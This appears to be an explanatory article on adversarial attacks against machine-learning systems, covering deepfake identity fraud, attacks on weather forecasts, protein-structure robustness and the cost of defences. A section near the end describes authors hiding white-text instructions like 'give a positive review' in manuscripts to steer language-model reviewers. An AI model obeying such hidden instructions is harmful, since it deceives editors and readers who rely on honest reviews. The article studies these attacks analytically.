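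Schuckers's laboratory also tests face-swapping apps. One app produced a face that matched the target in every frame. Another looked convincing at a glance but could not follow the person's movements, and none of its frames matched. Schuckers said the laboratory began this work because most fakes in existing benchmark datasets did not match the people they were supposed to imitate. A detector that performs well on those datasets may therefore be catching fakes that the matcher would have rejected anyway.

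### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing whether a system detects presentation attacks. CEN/TS 18099, a European specification from late 2024, covers injection attacks but not presentation attacks, which remain under the ISO standard. Haider points out that passing either test does not show that a system is protected against the other attack. The European specification will be the starting point for an international standard on injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*.

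FIDO's Face Verification programme requires at least 10,000 test verifications and checks accuracy across skin tones, ages and genders, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*. Attacks must succeed less than 4% of the time, according to a manager at the identity-check company iProov quoted in Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability*. FIDO's requirements also address injection attacks, but Haider notes that they do not require vendors to have an independent laboratory attempt them. Version 5.0 tightens the limits on false acceptance and false rejection, bringing them closer to the US government's digital identity guidelines.

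A system that only just met the 4% limit would let in 18% of attackers who had five independent tries. The 4% figure covers only the masks, photos and videos that the laboratory used, and a criminal may have better ones.

The number of attempts in a test limits what we can conclude from it. If a system makes no errors in n independent tries, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Testing 10,000 strangers without a false acceptance therefore puts the false acceptance rate below about 0.03%, while 100 attacks without a success only put the attack success rate below about 3%. In February 2026 iProov announced that its product had blocked every injection attempt in an independent test at the "High" level of the European specification, according to InsiderPH's *iProov sets benchmark in fight vs AI deepfakes* (2026). That is a good result against the tools the laboratory tried,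 but the attack success rate it rules out depends on the number of attempts.

None of these programmes is designed mainly to test patterns computed to fool the matcher. A laboratory could include patterned glasses in a presentation test, but it would need to optimise them for the system under test. A test using glasses made for another model would measure only how well the attack transfers.

### Thirty-eight video calls in Spain

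In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia whom they accuse of trying to obtain electronic certificates in other people's names. These certificates let their holders sign documents digitally, and police say he meant to use the signatures for fraud. He allegedly made 38 attempts under more than 30 real identities. In Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, police say he held a forged identity card up to his webcam while software altered his face to match the photo on it. They say he also set up lamps with coloured bulbs to make the card shimmer as if it had real holograms.

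By this account, the attack combined a forged physical card, shown to a real camera, with a form of camera-feed injection, in which software altered the attacker's face before the company's staff saw the video. A short processing delay exposed his real face for about a second. The certificate company had already reported a series of suspicious requests, so the police investigation did not depend on that glimpse alone.

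Police have not said how many of the attempts succeeded, as Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) notes. The case still shows the weakness of limiting attempts per identity. He made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 people, an average of less than 1.3 each, so a limit of five would rarely have stopped him. A limit per device might not have stopped him quickly either. Investigators linked him to 24 mobile devices and more than 320 phone lines, most of them registered under stolen identities, and he hid his internet connections behind VPNs.

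### Forty-seven bank accounts in Amsterdam

At a Dutch court hearing in March 2026, prosecutors said a man had opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). In June, the court put the number at 47. It sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of them suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank just over 13,000 euros, as Security.nl's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports.

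ABN AMRO asked applicants for an identity document and a selfie. The man got some of the documents by advertising an Amsterdam flat and asking would-be tenants for copies. The court described three ways of making the two faces agree:

- He submitted a selfie that blended his own face with the face on the document.
- He pasted another photo of the victim, taken from social media or an earlier data leak, onto the document.
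- He put a blend of the two faces on the document itself.

The blends fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a picture midway between two faces can match both. Changing the document also gave him control of both pictures that the matcher compared. A better matcher would not necessarily have helped, since two pictures of the same face ought to match. The bank would have had to check that the document was genuine, for instance by reading a passport's chip.

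He made the mistake of opening an account with a woman's passport and a selfie of a man, and an internal warning about it led the bank to investigate in May 2025. His phone held 39 identity documents and instructions for getting around Jumio, a commercial identity check. Criminals used the accounts when they called victims and pretended to be bank staff, and some victims lost money.

It is unclear how the false selfies entered the bank's system. Prosecutors spoke of false biometric data "injected" into it and of fake videos, according to Security.nl's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. But Brightside, which sells security training, notes in *Deepfake Bank Fraud* that public reports do not establish whether he uploaded the images or replaced a live camera feed. If he uploaded them, the bank can defend itself by requiring a live recording, but if he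 replaced the feed, it needs to detect injection.

Brightside also describes a Hong Kong case from April 2025, in which a group allegedly used blended faces and 21 stolen identity cards to submit 44 account applications, about 30 of which succeeded. If those figures are right, the attack worked about two times in three, so a limit of five tries would have made little difference.

### How common the attacks are

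Most figures on the growth of these attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. Entrust, one such company, claims that injection attacks rose 40% in a year and that deepfakes account for one in five biometric fraud attempts, according to Digital Watch's *Why detecting deepfakes is no longer enough to stay secure*. A vendor can count only the attempts it detects among its own customers, so better detection raises the count even if the number of attacks stays the same. The 40% rise is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it could be an increase from 10 to 14 attacks per 100,000 checks or from 1,000 to 1,400.

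The blended selfies are adversarial examples in the broad sense used here, as the altered phishing pages were, but the reported accounts from the Spanish police and the Dutch court don't mention anyone using gradients or otherwise computing a pattern to fool a matcher. The $77 million tax fraud in China, described earlier, also relied on stolen photos and deepfakes.

These few cases don't rule out that a criminal has computed such a pattern. Even the Dutch evidence leaves some doubt, since a man who tries several blends and keeps the kind that passes is running a crude query attack by hand. But a face-swapping program requires no knowledge of the matcher, and it worked for dozens of accounts. Criminals would have more reason to compute a pattern if a check reliably blocked injected video and recognised masks, because they would then have to show their own faces to a real camera.

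## Models used under control in science

Banks have to accept payments and selfies from strangers, but scientists can often choose every input their model receives. Suppose a biology team trains a model to count cells in pictures from its own microscope. A stranger can't submit a picture, never sees a count and would gain nothing from a wrong one. The argument that such models face little adversarial risk has three premises:

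- The inputs come from instruments that the team controls.
- Outsiders cannot query the model.
- Nobody gains from a wrong output.

Raff and colleagues reason similarly about companies. They expect fewer evasion attempts against a model used internally than against a customer-facing fraud model.

The three premises give different protection. An outsider who can't reach the inputs can't evade the model, however much they know about it. An outsider who can't query the model may still prepare a transfer attack, or use gradients if the team has published the parameters. If nobody gains from an error, an attack is unlikely, but the model can still fail by accident. All three hold for the cell counter, but none holds securely for weather forecasting.

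### Weather models and other people's instruments

Weather services have traditionally forecast by solving physical equations on supercomputers. A learned weather model instead finds patterns in past weather and uses them to predict the next state of the atmosphere. The version of Google's GenCast that researchers attacked describes that state with more than five million values at 65,160 points on a global grid. It takes the two latest states, predicts the state 12 hours later, and uses that prediction as an input for the next step.

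Few instruments sit exactly on a grid point, so software estimates the value at each point by combining nearby observations with an earlier short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation. For example, if the forecast gives 18°C, a satellite gives 20°C and the software gives them equal weight, the grid value is 19°C. An attacker who raised the satellite's reading by 1°C would raise the grid value by only 0.5°C.

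Weather forecasters don't own most of the instruments that supply their data. According to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025), satellites supply about 90% of the assimilated data. American agencies operate 49 of the satellites, European agencies 14 and Chinese agencies 3. A weather service may therefore depend on measurements from rival countries.

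An attacker doesn't need to query most leading weather models, because their developers have published the parameters. Keeping the parameters secret would help, because a service that issues a forecast every 12 hours would take 500 days to answer 1,000 queries, which is a small number for a black-box attack.

### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues used GenCast's parameters to compute small changes to two consecutive input states, so that the forecast for a chosen place two days later would show extreme weather. GenCast starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in 40 steps. That is too many to compute a gradient through, so the researchers used a two-step approximation and improved the changes over 50 rounds. After each round, they scaled the changes back so that, for each variable, the changes averaged zero and stayed within a noise limit.

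The researchers based the limit on what one satellite could plausibly contribute. About 100 satellites feed the assimilation system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), so one accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error on average. They allowed a smaller increase in noise, at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the error in the short-range forecast used for assimilation.

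The tests covered 100 places drawn from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, each at a random time in 2022. Weather counted as "extreme" if it departed from normal by more than a 99th-percentile threshold.

| Variable | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | Chance of detection at that level | Average change at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 3.07% | 30.7 m/s |
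| Temperature | about 0.08% | 2.96% | 24.6°C |
| Precipitation over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 0.20% | 221 mm |

The change in wind speed is 111 km/h, close to hurricane strength. The detection figures come from a statistical test that assumes the defender knows exactly how much natural noise to expect, which no weather service does.

The attack could also hide real events. When the researchers altered the data from two and a half days before Cyclone Amphan peaked in 2020, the forecast rain disappeared from the target region. In the altered forecast, the storm plausibly rained itself out over the sea. They also moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Their attempt to hide the European heat wave of 2006 was less convincing, because it produced summer temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea.

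The paper describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. That description is misleading, because the percentages limit the amount of noise rather than the number of altered values, and in the tests the attack could slightly alter every value on the grid. Imgrund and colleagues defend global changes by pointing out that a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every grid point about twice a day.

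They also altered the finished grid rather than a satellite's own readings. A real attacker would have to find false readings that still produced the right grid after the software blended them with everyone else's data. The attacker would also have to keep doing this, because each new forecast could correct the last. The experiment is strong evidence that GenCast is sensitive to tiny changes, but weaker evidence that the operator of one satellite could steer its forecasts.

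### Who would gain from a false forecast

Someone could gain from attacking a weather model because people act on forecasts. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) lists farming, energy and commodities trading among the businesses that a false forecast could affect. Climate predictions also influence insurance costs and property prices.

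Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, give the example of a trader who wants a forecast to show a hurricane heading for a region full of oil refineries. Their attack targets the storm's forecast track, which two programs produce. GraphCast, a learned model with public parameters, forecasts the weather. TempestExtremes then finds the cyclone's path by applying expert rules, such as looking for low pressure with a warm core.

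TempestExtremes has no gradient to follow, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it and used that network to compute the changes. Cyclones occupy fewer than 0.01% of locations at any moment, so a network that never predicted one would be almost perfectly accurate. To avoid this, the researchers trained the network to recognise a small area around each storm, with the highest value at the centre. The attack combines a transfer attack on TempestExtremes with white-box access to another part of the system.

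Criminals may already have found a simpler way to profit, by changing the temperature record that a bet depends on. Deng and colleagues mention that French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. If the suspicion is correct, an outsider had both a motive and a way to reach a weather instrument, but this wasn't an attack on a learned model.

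Mahendran and colleagues, writing for a European Union programme that ECMWF helps run, know of no adversarial attack on a weather model outside research. They think such an attack would take considerable expertise and sustained effort. Imgrund and colleagues likewise consider one beyond most cybercriminals but attractive to states. A state that operates a satellite would not need to break into it.

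### Proteins without an attacker

Protein structure prediction fits the low-risk argument much better. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. The neural networks AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold predict this shape from the sequence of residues. Related proteins often differ by a few residues and still fold alike, so a small change to the sequence should usually leave the prediction almost the same.

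Small changes to a protein's sequence sometimes greatly change the shape a model predicts for it. *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (2021) searched for sequences that were close to an original but made RoseTTAFold predict a different shape. It measured closeness with BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. The predicted shapes moved by between 0.119 and 34.162 ångströms, depending on the protein. The larger figure is roughly the width of a small protein. *AF2-Mutation* (2023) attacked AlphaFold2 without using gradients and found that changing three residues could dramatically alter some predictions.

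The RoseTTAFold study uses root-mean-square distance, which is the square root of the average squared movement. If 90 of 100 atoms stay in place and the other 10 move by 30 ångströms each, the result is √(0.1 × 30²), or about 9.5 ångströms. A large value can therefore come from one loose end of the chain moving while the rest of the structure stays the same.

It is hard to see who would carry out this attack. A biologist who enters a sequence wants the right structure, and entering a different sequence only gives her a prediction for a different protein. The altered sequences are more useful as a test of which predictions to trust. In the RoseTTAFold study, predictions that changed most under attack also tended to be furthest from the true structure, with a correlation of 0.917. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) also finds large differences between sequences, and proposes using them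 to identify structures biologists shouldn't rely on.

Such a test can raise false alarms, since a few substitutions sometimes change a real protein's shape. A large change in the predicted structure is a reason to check it in the laboratory, but doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

### Altered scans and altered records

The same medical imaging model can be safe in one use and exposed to attack in another. When a hospital uses it to look for tumours in its own scans, the doctor and the patient both want the right answer. But if an insurer uses it to decide whether to pay 8,000 euros for a treatment, the clinic that sends the scan controls the input, learns the decision and earns money when the model finds a tumour that isn't there.

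Raff and colleagues discuss an attack of this general kind, which they attribute to Finlayson and co-authors (2019), in which someone alters a scan to change a diagnosis from benign to cancer or the reverse. They argue that accessing and altering the scan unnoticed would take considerably more effort than changing the patient's medical record, which achieves the same result.

The reply is convincing for an intruder in a hospital's network, who could presumably reach the records as well as the scans, but less so for a dishonest clinic, which produces the scan itself. If the insurer's model checks the scan against the written diagnosis, a false record alone won't get the claim paid. But the clinic could send a scan of another patient who has a tumour, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A computed change to the scan would become worthwhile only if the insurer could recognise reused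 scans.

### Natural error and worst-case error

A model with no attackers still faces noise, broken instruments and conditions that differ from its training data. Its natural error is how often, or how badly, it goes wrong under the disturbances that actually occur. Its worst-case error, which can differ greatly from the natural error, is the same measure under the most harmful change within a stated limit. Adversarial training searches for that change.

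Errors with a shared cause may add up instead of cancelling as random errors do, so they can shift a model's score substantially even without an attacker. In the earlier fraud example, the most harmful change shifted the score by 0.5, while random changes of the same size typically shifted it by about 0.05. Suppose a laboratory uses the same weighted sum on 100 measurements, and one sensor supplies the 50 that have a weight of 0.1. If every reading from that sensor is 0.05 too high, the score rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, which is half the worst case and five times the typical random error.

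GenCast forecasts well even though the grid always contains natural errors much larger than the noise the attack added.

The evidence for FourCastNet, another learned weather model, is less clear. Its developers added random noise to the inputs and found that the average of many such forecasts stayed close to the undisturbed one. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, then used the model's parameters to compute changes to the inputs. One attack changed only the temperature near the ground, worldwide, and its total size was 56.5% of the random noise. Another changed that temperature only around South America, and its total size was 10.5% of the noise. Both altered the forecasts considerably, although the regional attack didn't produce the temperatures the researchers intended.

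Arif and colleagues conclude that crafted changes do more harm than larger random ones. But the random noise was spread over 20.8 million values (20 variables at about a million grid points each), while the regional attack was concentrated in 60,000. The average change per value in that region was therefore about twice as large as the random noise (0.105 × √(20.8 million / 60,000) ≈ 2). For the worldwide temperature attack, it was about two and a half times as large. A fairer comparison would add equally strong random noise to the same values.

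Some weather models fail under random noise alone. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) added heavy noise to the inputs of five models. Aurora and SFNO tended to remove the noise and return to realistic weather. Pangu reduced it but settled into physically unrealistic patterns. The noise severely disturbed the forecasts of GraphCast and AIFS. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), the model kept the structure of its hurricane forecast even under strong random noise.

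Errors can grow in these models because each prediction becomes the next input. A model that forecasts six hours at a time takes 40 steps to reach ten days. If each step enlarged an error by 10%, the error would grow to about 45 times its original size (1.1⁴⁰).

### Simulation error as the adversary in particle physics

Particle physicists have used adversarial training to guard against errors that no attacker caused. High-energy collisions produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and a classifier called a jet tagger estimates which kind of particle started each jet. The true label of a real jet is unknown, so physicists train taggers on simulated collisions, where the label is known. The simulation is never perfect, and a tagger may learn details that don't occur in real data.

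Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, used adversarial attacks to stand in for errors in the simulation. They measured how much slight changes to the inputs reduced the tagger's performance, then trained it on the changed inputs. A tagger that depends on a tiny detail of the simulation does badly in this training, so it learns to rely on larger differences between the kinds of jet.

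A later paper, *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training* (2023), states that the main concern in physics is whether a tagger trained on simulation also works on real data, not whether it resists attackers. It reports that adversarially trained taggers did better than ordinary ones on inputs shifted up or down. The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large detectors at the European laboratory CERN, has since applied the method to a newer generation of taggers. The more robust taggers also showed closer agreement between simulation and real data, most clearly for jets from the lighter particles.

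A worst-case change is only a substitute for a simulation error. An attack uses the most harmful combination of changes, whereas a simulation may be wrong in a way no attack would produce, such as a steady shift in one quantity. The 2023 paper cites other work in which adversarial training failed to capture the uncertainties that physicists care about. Measured agreement with real collisions is therefore better evidence that a tagger works than robust accuracy is.

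The method suits weather forecasting less well, because a small difference in today's atmosphere can lead to different weather next week, whereas a slightly distorted jet should normally keep its label. Mahendran and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore small changes may forecast worse. They would use such training only where a model reacts strongly to a small change that shouldn't matter.

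### How a team loses control

A scientific model can become exposed to attack even if its parameters don't change. Researchers publish data and models so that others can check their work, which gives everyone white-box access. This does little harm while the team controls the inputs, as with the cell counter, but it matters more once the team accepts outside data.

Several institutions can also train a model together through federated learning, in which each one trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model updates. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment by Chichifoi and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a few participants distorted temperature forecasts over large regions. The other participants can't easily detect this kind of poisoning because they never see each other's data.

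Attackers can also reach a scientific model through public contributions. Suppose ecologists train a model to identify animals in photographs that volunteers upload, and a planning office starts using the resulting map of protected species. An opponent of a new road then has a reason to upload an altered photograph that the model will label as a rare newt. The ecologists may not know that the planning office is using their map.

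The attacker can also be a member of the team. A researcher who wants a particular result has the parameters, the data and unlimited queries. If each way of preparing the data has a 5% chance of producing a false discovery, and he tries 20 independent ways, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. He can then report only the version that worked. If he does this knowingly, it fits the definition of an attack, because he has searched for an input that makes the system err and gains a publication from it. If he has convinced himself that the last version was the right one, it is an honest error with the same effect on the published result.

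### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

Peer review became vulnerable to adversarial attacks when reviewers began giving manuscripts to language models. The author writes the model's input and benefits from a favourable review. If the reviewer uses a public chatbot, the author can test the manuscript on the same chatbot before submitting it.

An author can use indirect prompt injection to attack a language model that reviews papers. The author adds a sentence such as "give a positive review" in white letters on a white page, where a human reader won't notice it. Software that extracts the text from the file ignores its colour, so the model receives the sentence along with the rest of the paper.

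*Nikkei Asia* reported in July 2025 that some manuscripts contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before publication. It sorted the instructions into four types, from simple requests for praise to detailed frameworks for evaluating the paper. The true number of manuscripts may be higher, since an author can include the instructions during review and delete them before posting the paper.

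The study rejects the defence that the hidden text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favoured the author. A trap would work just as well if it asked for a harmless phrase that the author could recognise in the review. The study accepts that motives probably varied, with some authors copying the trick naively and others planning to manipulate the review. It calls for consistent policies on using AI in academic evaluation.

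It isn't clear that these instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added an existing hidden instruction to two papers that a leading machine learning conference, ICLR, had rejected. It then asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to review them, repeating the test five times. The model ignored the request not to highlight any weaknesses. Its reviews were positive, but it also rated the papers very highly without the hidden text. Two papers and one model are too few to show that hidden instructions generally fail, and a more carefully written one might succeed. In this test, though, an author would have gained nothing from the attack, because the model already overrated papers that human reviewers had rejected.

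## Comparing the risks and choosing defences

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse on ordinary inputs, so an operator has to decide how many extra errors the protection is worth. Raff and colleagues offer a formula for this, which uses five quantities:

- A, the ordinary model's accuracy on ordinary inputs
- z, the accuracy that a robust version loses
- p, the attack rate
- cₙ, the cost of an ordinary error
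- cₐ, the cost of an error that an attacker causes

### The break-even point

The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. The average cost of errors per input is then:

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The first term in each line is the cost of ordinary errors and the second is the cost of attacks. Setting the two lines equal and solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

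z = A · p · cₐ / (cₙ(1 − p) + p · cₐ)

The paper's simplified equation omits a factor of z, and its next equation has a minus sign that should be a plus, but neither error affects this result.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the formula reduces to z = A · p. For a model that is 95% accurate when 1% of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are attacks. The ordinary model gets all 100 wrong, along with 5% of the other 9,900, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy gets 5.95% of all 10,000 wrong, which is also 595.

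If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, robustness is rarely worthwhile. The robust CIFAR-10 models described earlier lost 7.9 points of accuracy on average, which would be justified only if more than 8% of inputs were attacks. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend against robust models for most companies.

The computation needed for robust training strengthens their case. They estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues report a ninefold increase for a ten-step attack, so the higher figures presumably include larger models and more data.

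If every error costs the same amount c, a robust model saves c(A · p − z) per input. Suppose an error costs 50 euros, the robust model loses 0.5 percentage points of accuracy and building it costs an extra 200,000 euros. It then saves 50 × (0.0095 − 0.005) = 0.225 euros per input and recovers the extra cost after about 890,000 inputs. If retraining costs the same sum every quarter, the model needs that many inputs each quarter to break even. If it loses a full percentage point, it never recovers the cost, because the saving per input is negative.

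### When attacks cost more and often fail

Equal costs are unrealistic for a lender, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. When a lender approves an honest borrower by mistake, the borrower may still repay the money or a court may order repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't help recover it. The researchers suggest that the costs of these two mistakes could differ by orders of magnitude.

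If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even loss in the earlier example rises from 0.95 to 47.7 percentage points. A robust model with 47.3% accuracy would then be as good a choice as an ordinary model with 95% accuracy. No lender would use a model that inaccurate, but the general recommendation clearly depends heavily on the ratio of the two costs.

The figure is so high partly because the formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In a deployed system, rules and reviewers stop some attacks that fool the model. A more realistic calculation uses sₙ, the share of attacks that succeed against the whole system with the ordinary model, and sᵣ, the share that succeed with the robust one. Robustness pays, before training costs, when:

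p · cₐ · (sₙ − sᵣ) > z · cₙ · (1 − p)

The left side is the saving from attacks that no longer succeed, and the right side is the cost of additional ordinary errors. If robustness cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 15%, the break-even loss in the lender's example falls from 47.7 to 15.2 points.

The same inequality applies to any defence that inconveniences honest users, such as a detector of injected video. Here, z is the share of honest users whom the defence wrongly stops.

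### Three systems compared

The table applies the inequality to a card-fraud scorer, a face check for new bank accounts and the cell counter described earlier. Three of the fraud scorer's values are rounded from the official statistics discussed earlier: the attack rate, the success rate without the defence and the cost of an attack. All the other values are assumptions.

| | Fraud scorer | Face check | Cell counter |
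|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate, p | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Cost of a successful attack, cₐ | €80 | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Cost of an ordinary error, cₙ | €2 | €20 | €5 |
| Attacks that succeed without the defence, sₙ | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Attacks that succeed with it, sᵣ | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Largest accuracy loss worth accepting | 0.30 points | 3.0 points | 0.02 points |

Of every million payments the fraud scorer checks, 500 are attacks, and the defence stops 75 that would otherwise have succeeded. This saves the bank 6,000 euros, as much as it would lose by wrongly refusing 3,000 honest customers. A robust model that lost as much accuracy as the image models did would cost the bank far more than it saved, though the loss of accuracy may be smaller on payment data.

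The face check can justify a loss of accuracy ten times as large, because each false account does so much damage. But if attackers use blended selfies and face-swapping software, as in the Spanish and Dutch cases, making the matcher robust to computed patterns would hardly reduce their success rate, so no loss of accuracy would be worthwhile. A detector of injected video that achieved the reduction in the table could wrongly stop up to 3% of honest applicants and still break even.

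For the cell counter, even a defence that stops every attack isn't worth a noticeable loss of accuracy. If nobody attacks it, the break-even loss is zero. A laboratory may still want adversarial training for other reasons, as particle physicists do. If the training makes the model more accurate on real data, z is negative and the training can be worthwhile even without attackers.

### What the calculation leaves out

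The attack rate is fixed in the inequality, but attackers respond to defences. The card thief in the earlier example pays 20 euros per card and earns 200 from each success, so he needs a success rate above 10%. If a defence reduces his rate from 15% to 9%, his profit of 10 euros per card becomes a loss of 2. He will probably stop, and the bank then avoids all of his fraud instead of 40% of it. He may move to another bank, whose attack rate will rise even though it has changed nothing.

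Rare, very large losses are also hard to include. Everyday fraud in the table costs the bank 0.0005 × 0.30 × 80 = 0.012 euros per payment. An attack that succeeds once in 10 million payments and costs 5 million euros adds 0.50 euros per payment, about 40 times as much. A bank could process millions of payments before the first such attack, and until then its records would contain no evidence of the risk. Averages also count one loss of 5 million euros the same as 5 million losses of one euro, although only the first could bankrupt a small company. Weather forecasting has the same problem, because a successful attack might happen once in decades but affect a whole region.

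Few operators know their attack rate. Raff and colleagues recommend that every operator thoroughly check a random sample of predictions to put an upper limit on it. If a sample of 3,000 contains no attacks, the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If errors on attacked and ordinary inputs are equally harmful and accuracy is 95%, a robust model can then lose at most 0.095 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and still be worth using. Most robust models lose more than that, so the operator can reject them without knowing the exact rate.

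Audits are less useful for estimating a very low rate. At the fraud scorer's rate of 0.05%, an operator would have to check 40,000 payments to find about 20 attacks. An audit also misses attacks that the reviewers don't recognise. A reviewer will count a convincing blended selfie as an ordinary customer's.

### Which attacks deserve attention

Raff and colleagues also rate combinations of attack and attacker for an average company. Their white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its defences and has the training data, which is more than white-box access alone provides. Their grey-box attacker knows some of the details, and their black-box attacker has minimal access, such as submitting inputs and receiving answers.

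| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Model extraction and privacy attacks | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

A "realistic" attack has a reasonable chance of success and a measurable effect, so a robust model would be an important defence against it. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the company is negligent. A "solvable" attack could happen, but tools other than a robust model deal with it well. An "impractical" attack requires so much information that it would cost the attacker an unreasonable amount.

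The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. One reason to rate evasion without white-box access as realistic is that the attacker only needs to submit inputs and see the results. Such attacks are still much less reliable than white-box ones. Raff and colleagues cite a test in which grey-box attackers with realistic gaps in their knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

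The rating "impractical" doesn't apply to companies that publish their models, as Google did with Magika, or sell them inside products, as antivirus companies do.

The main tool proposed against privacy attacks is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the output reveals little about any one person's record. The US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have used it. The noise makes the output somewhat less accurate, and the method can slow the copying of a model but not prevent it.

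Poisoning is the most doubtful rating for a bank, whose customers create new training records with every payment.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff and colleagues generally recommend against robust models, but they make exceptions for organisations at special risk, namely governments, banks and other financial institutions, and successful suppliers of models to other companies. They advise these organisations to list their models and the plausible attacks on each, make the riskiest models more robust, and change the surrounding process wherever that reduces the risk.

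### Cheaper defences

Changes to the surrounding system can reduce the number of attacks or their success rate without making the model less accurate. They still have drawbacks, such as extra work for staff or inconvenience for customers.

**Limiting queries.** Limits per account, device or card work best against attacks that need hundreds of answers. Requiring a payment card or security key to register makes each new account more expensive. Raff and colleagues advise making this barrier harder to overcome than the model, and watching for customers whose behaviour doesn't fit their apparent needs. For example, a translation service user who seems to live in France but queries many language pairs, none including French, may be copying the model.

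A face-recognition service can give attackers less feedback by returning "match" or "no match" instead of a score. An attacker then needs more queries, so query limits become more effective. But honest customers also learn less about why the system refused them.

Changing the model regularly, for example by retraining it every quarter, can make an attack obsolete. This defence is weaker against an attacker who uses many substitute models, as in the Gmail experiments.

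A company can protect its training data by signing each record and its label with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If somebody later changes "fraud" to "genuine", the signature no longer matches and the company can restore an earlier copy. An attacker then has to influence new data, for instance by getting a job as a labeller. Having several people label each record makes that harder. But signatures don't stop the criminal in the earlier example who poisons a bank's records with honest purchases.

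**Adding a second factor.** The step-up check described earlier is one example of this. Raff and colleagues also suggest that the Chinese tax office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key, so that a stolen photo would not have been enough.

For the fraud scorer, such a defence can cost less than a robust model. Of every million payments, 150 are successful attacks, which together cost 12,000 euros. Suppose the bank asks for confirmation of 20,000 payments, each request costs 10 cents in messages and abandoned purchases, and the requests stop half of the successful attacks. The bank then spends 2,000 euros to save 6,000. A robust model that stopped as many attacks but lost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy would wrongly refuse about 5,000 honest customers, which would cost 10,000 euros, more than the 6,000 saved.

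Confirmation requests also weaken the case for a robust model. Once they have halved the success rate to 15%, a robust model that halves it again saves only 3,000 euros per million payments, and the largest accuracy loss worth accepting falls from 0.30 to 0.15 points. An operator should therefore work out what a robust model adds after the cheaper defences are in place.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention adversarial examples by name. It divides AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Article 15 sets the requirements on adversarial attacks for high-risk systems.

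*Article 15*, published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised people who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A separate paragraph covers unintended errors and faults, and requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

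Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or require adversarial training. Security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which seems to allow query limits or a second authentication factor where they work better than adversarial training. This wording also leaves developers unsure how much protection is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and calls for technical standards and agreed ways of measuring robustness to address them.

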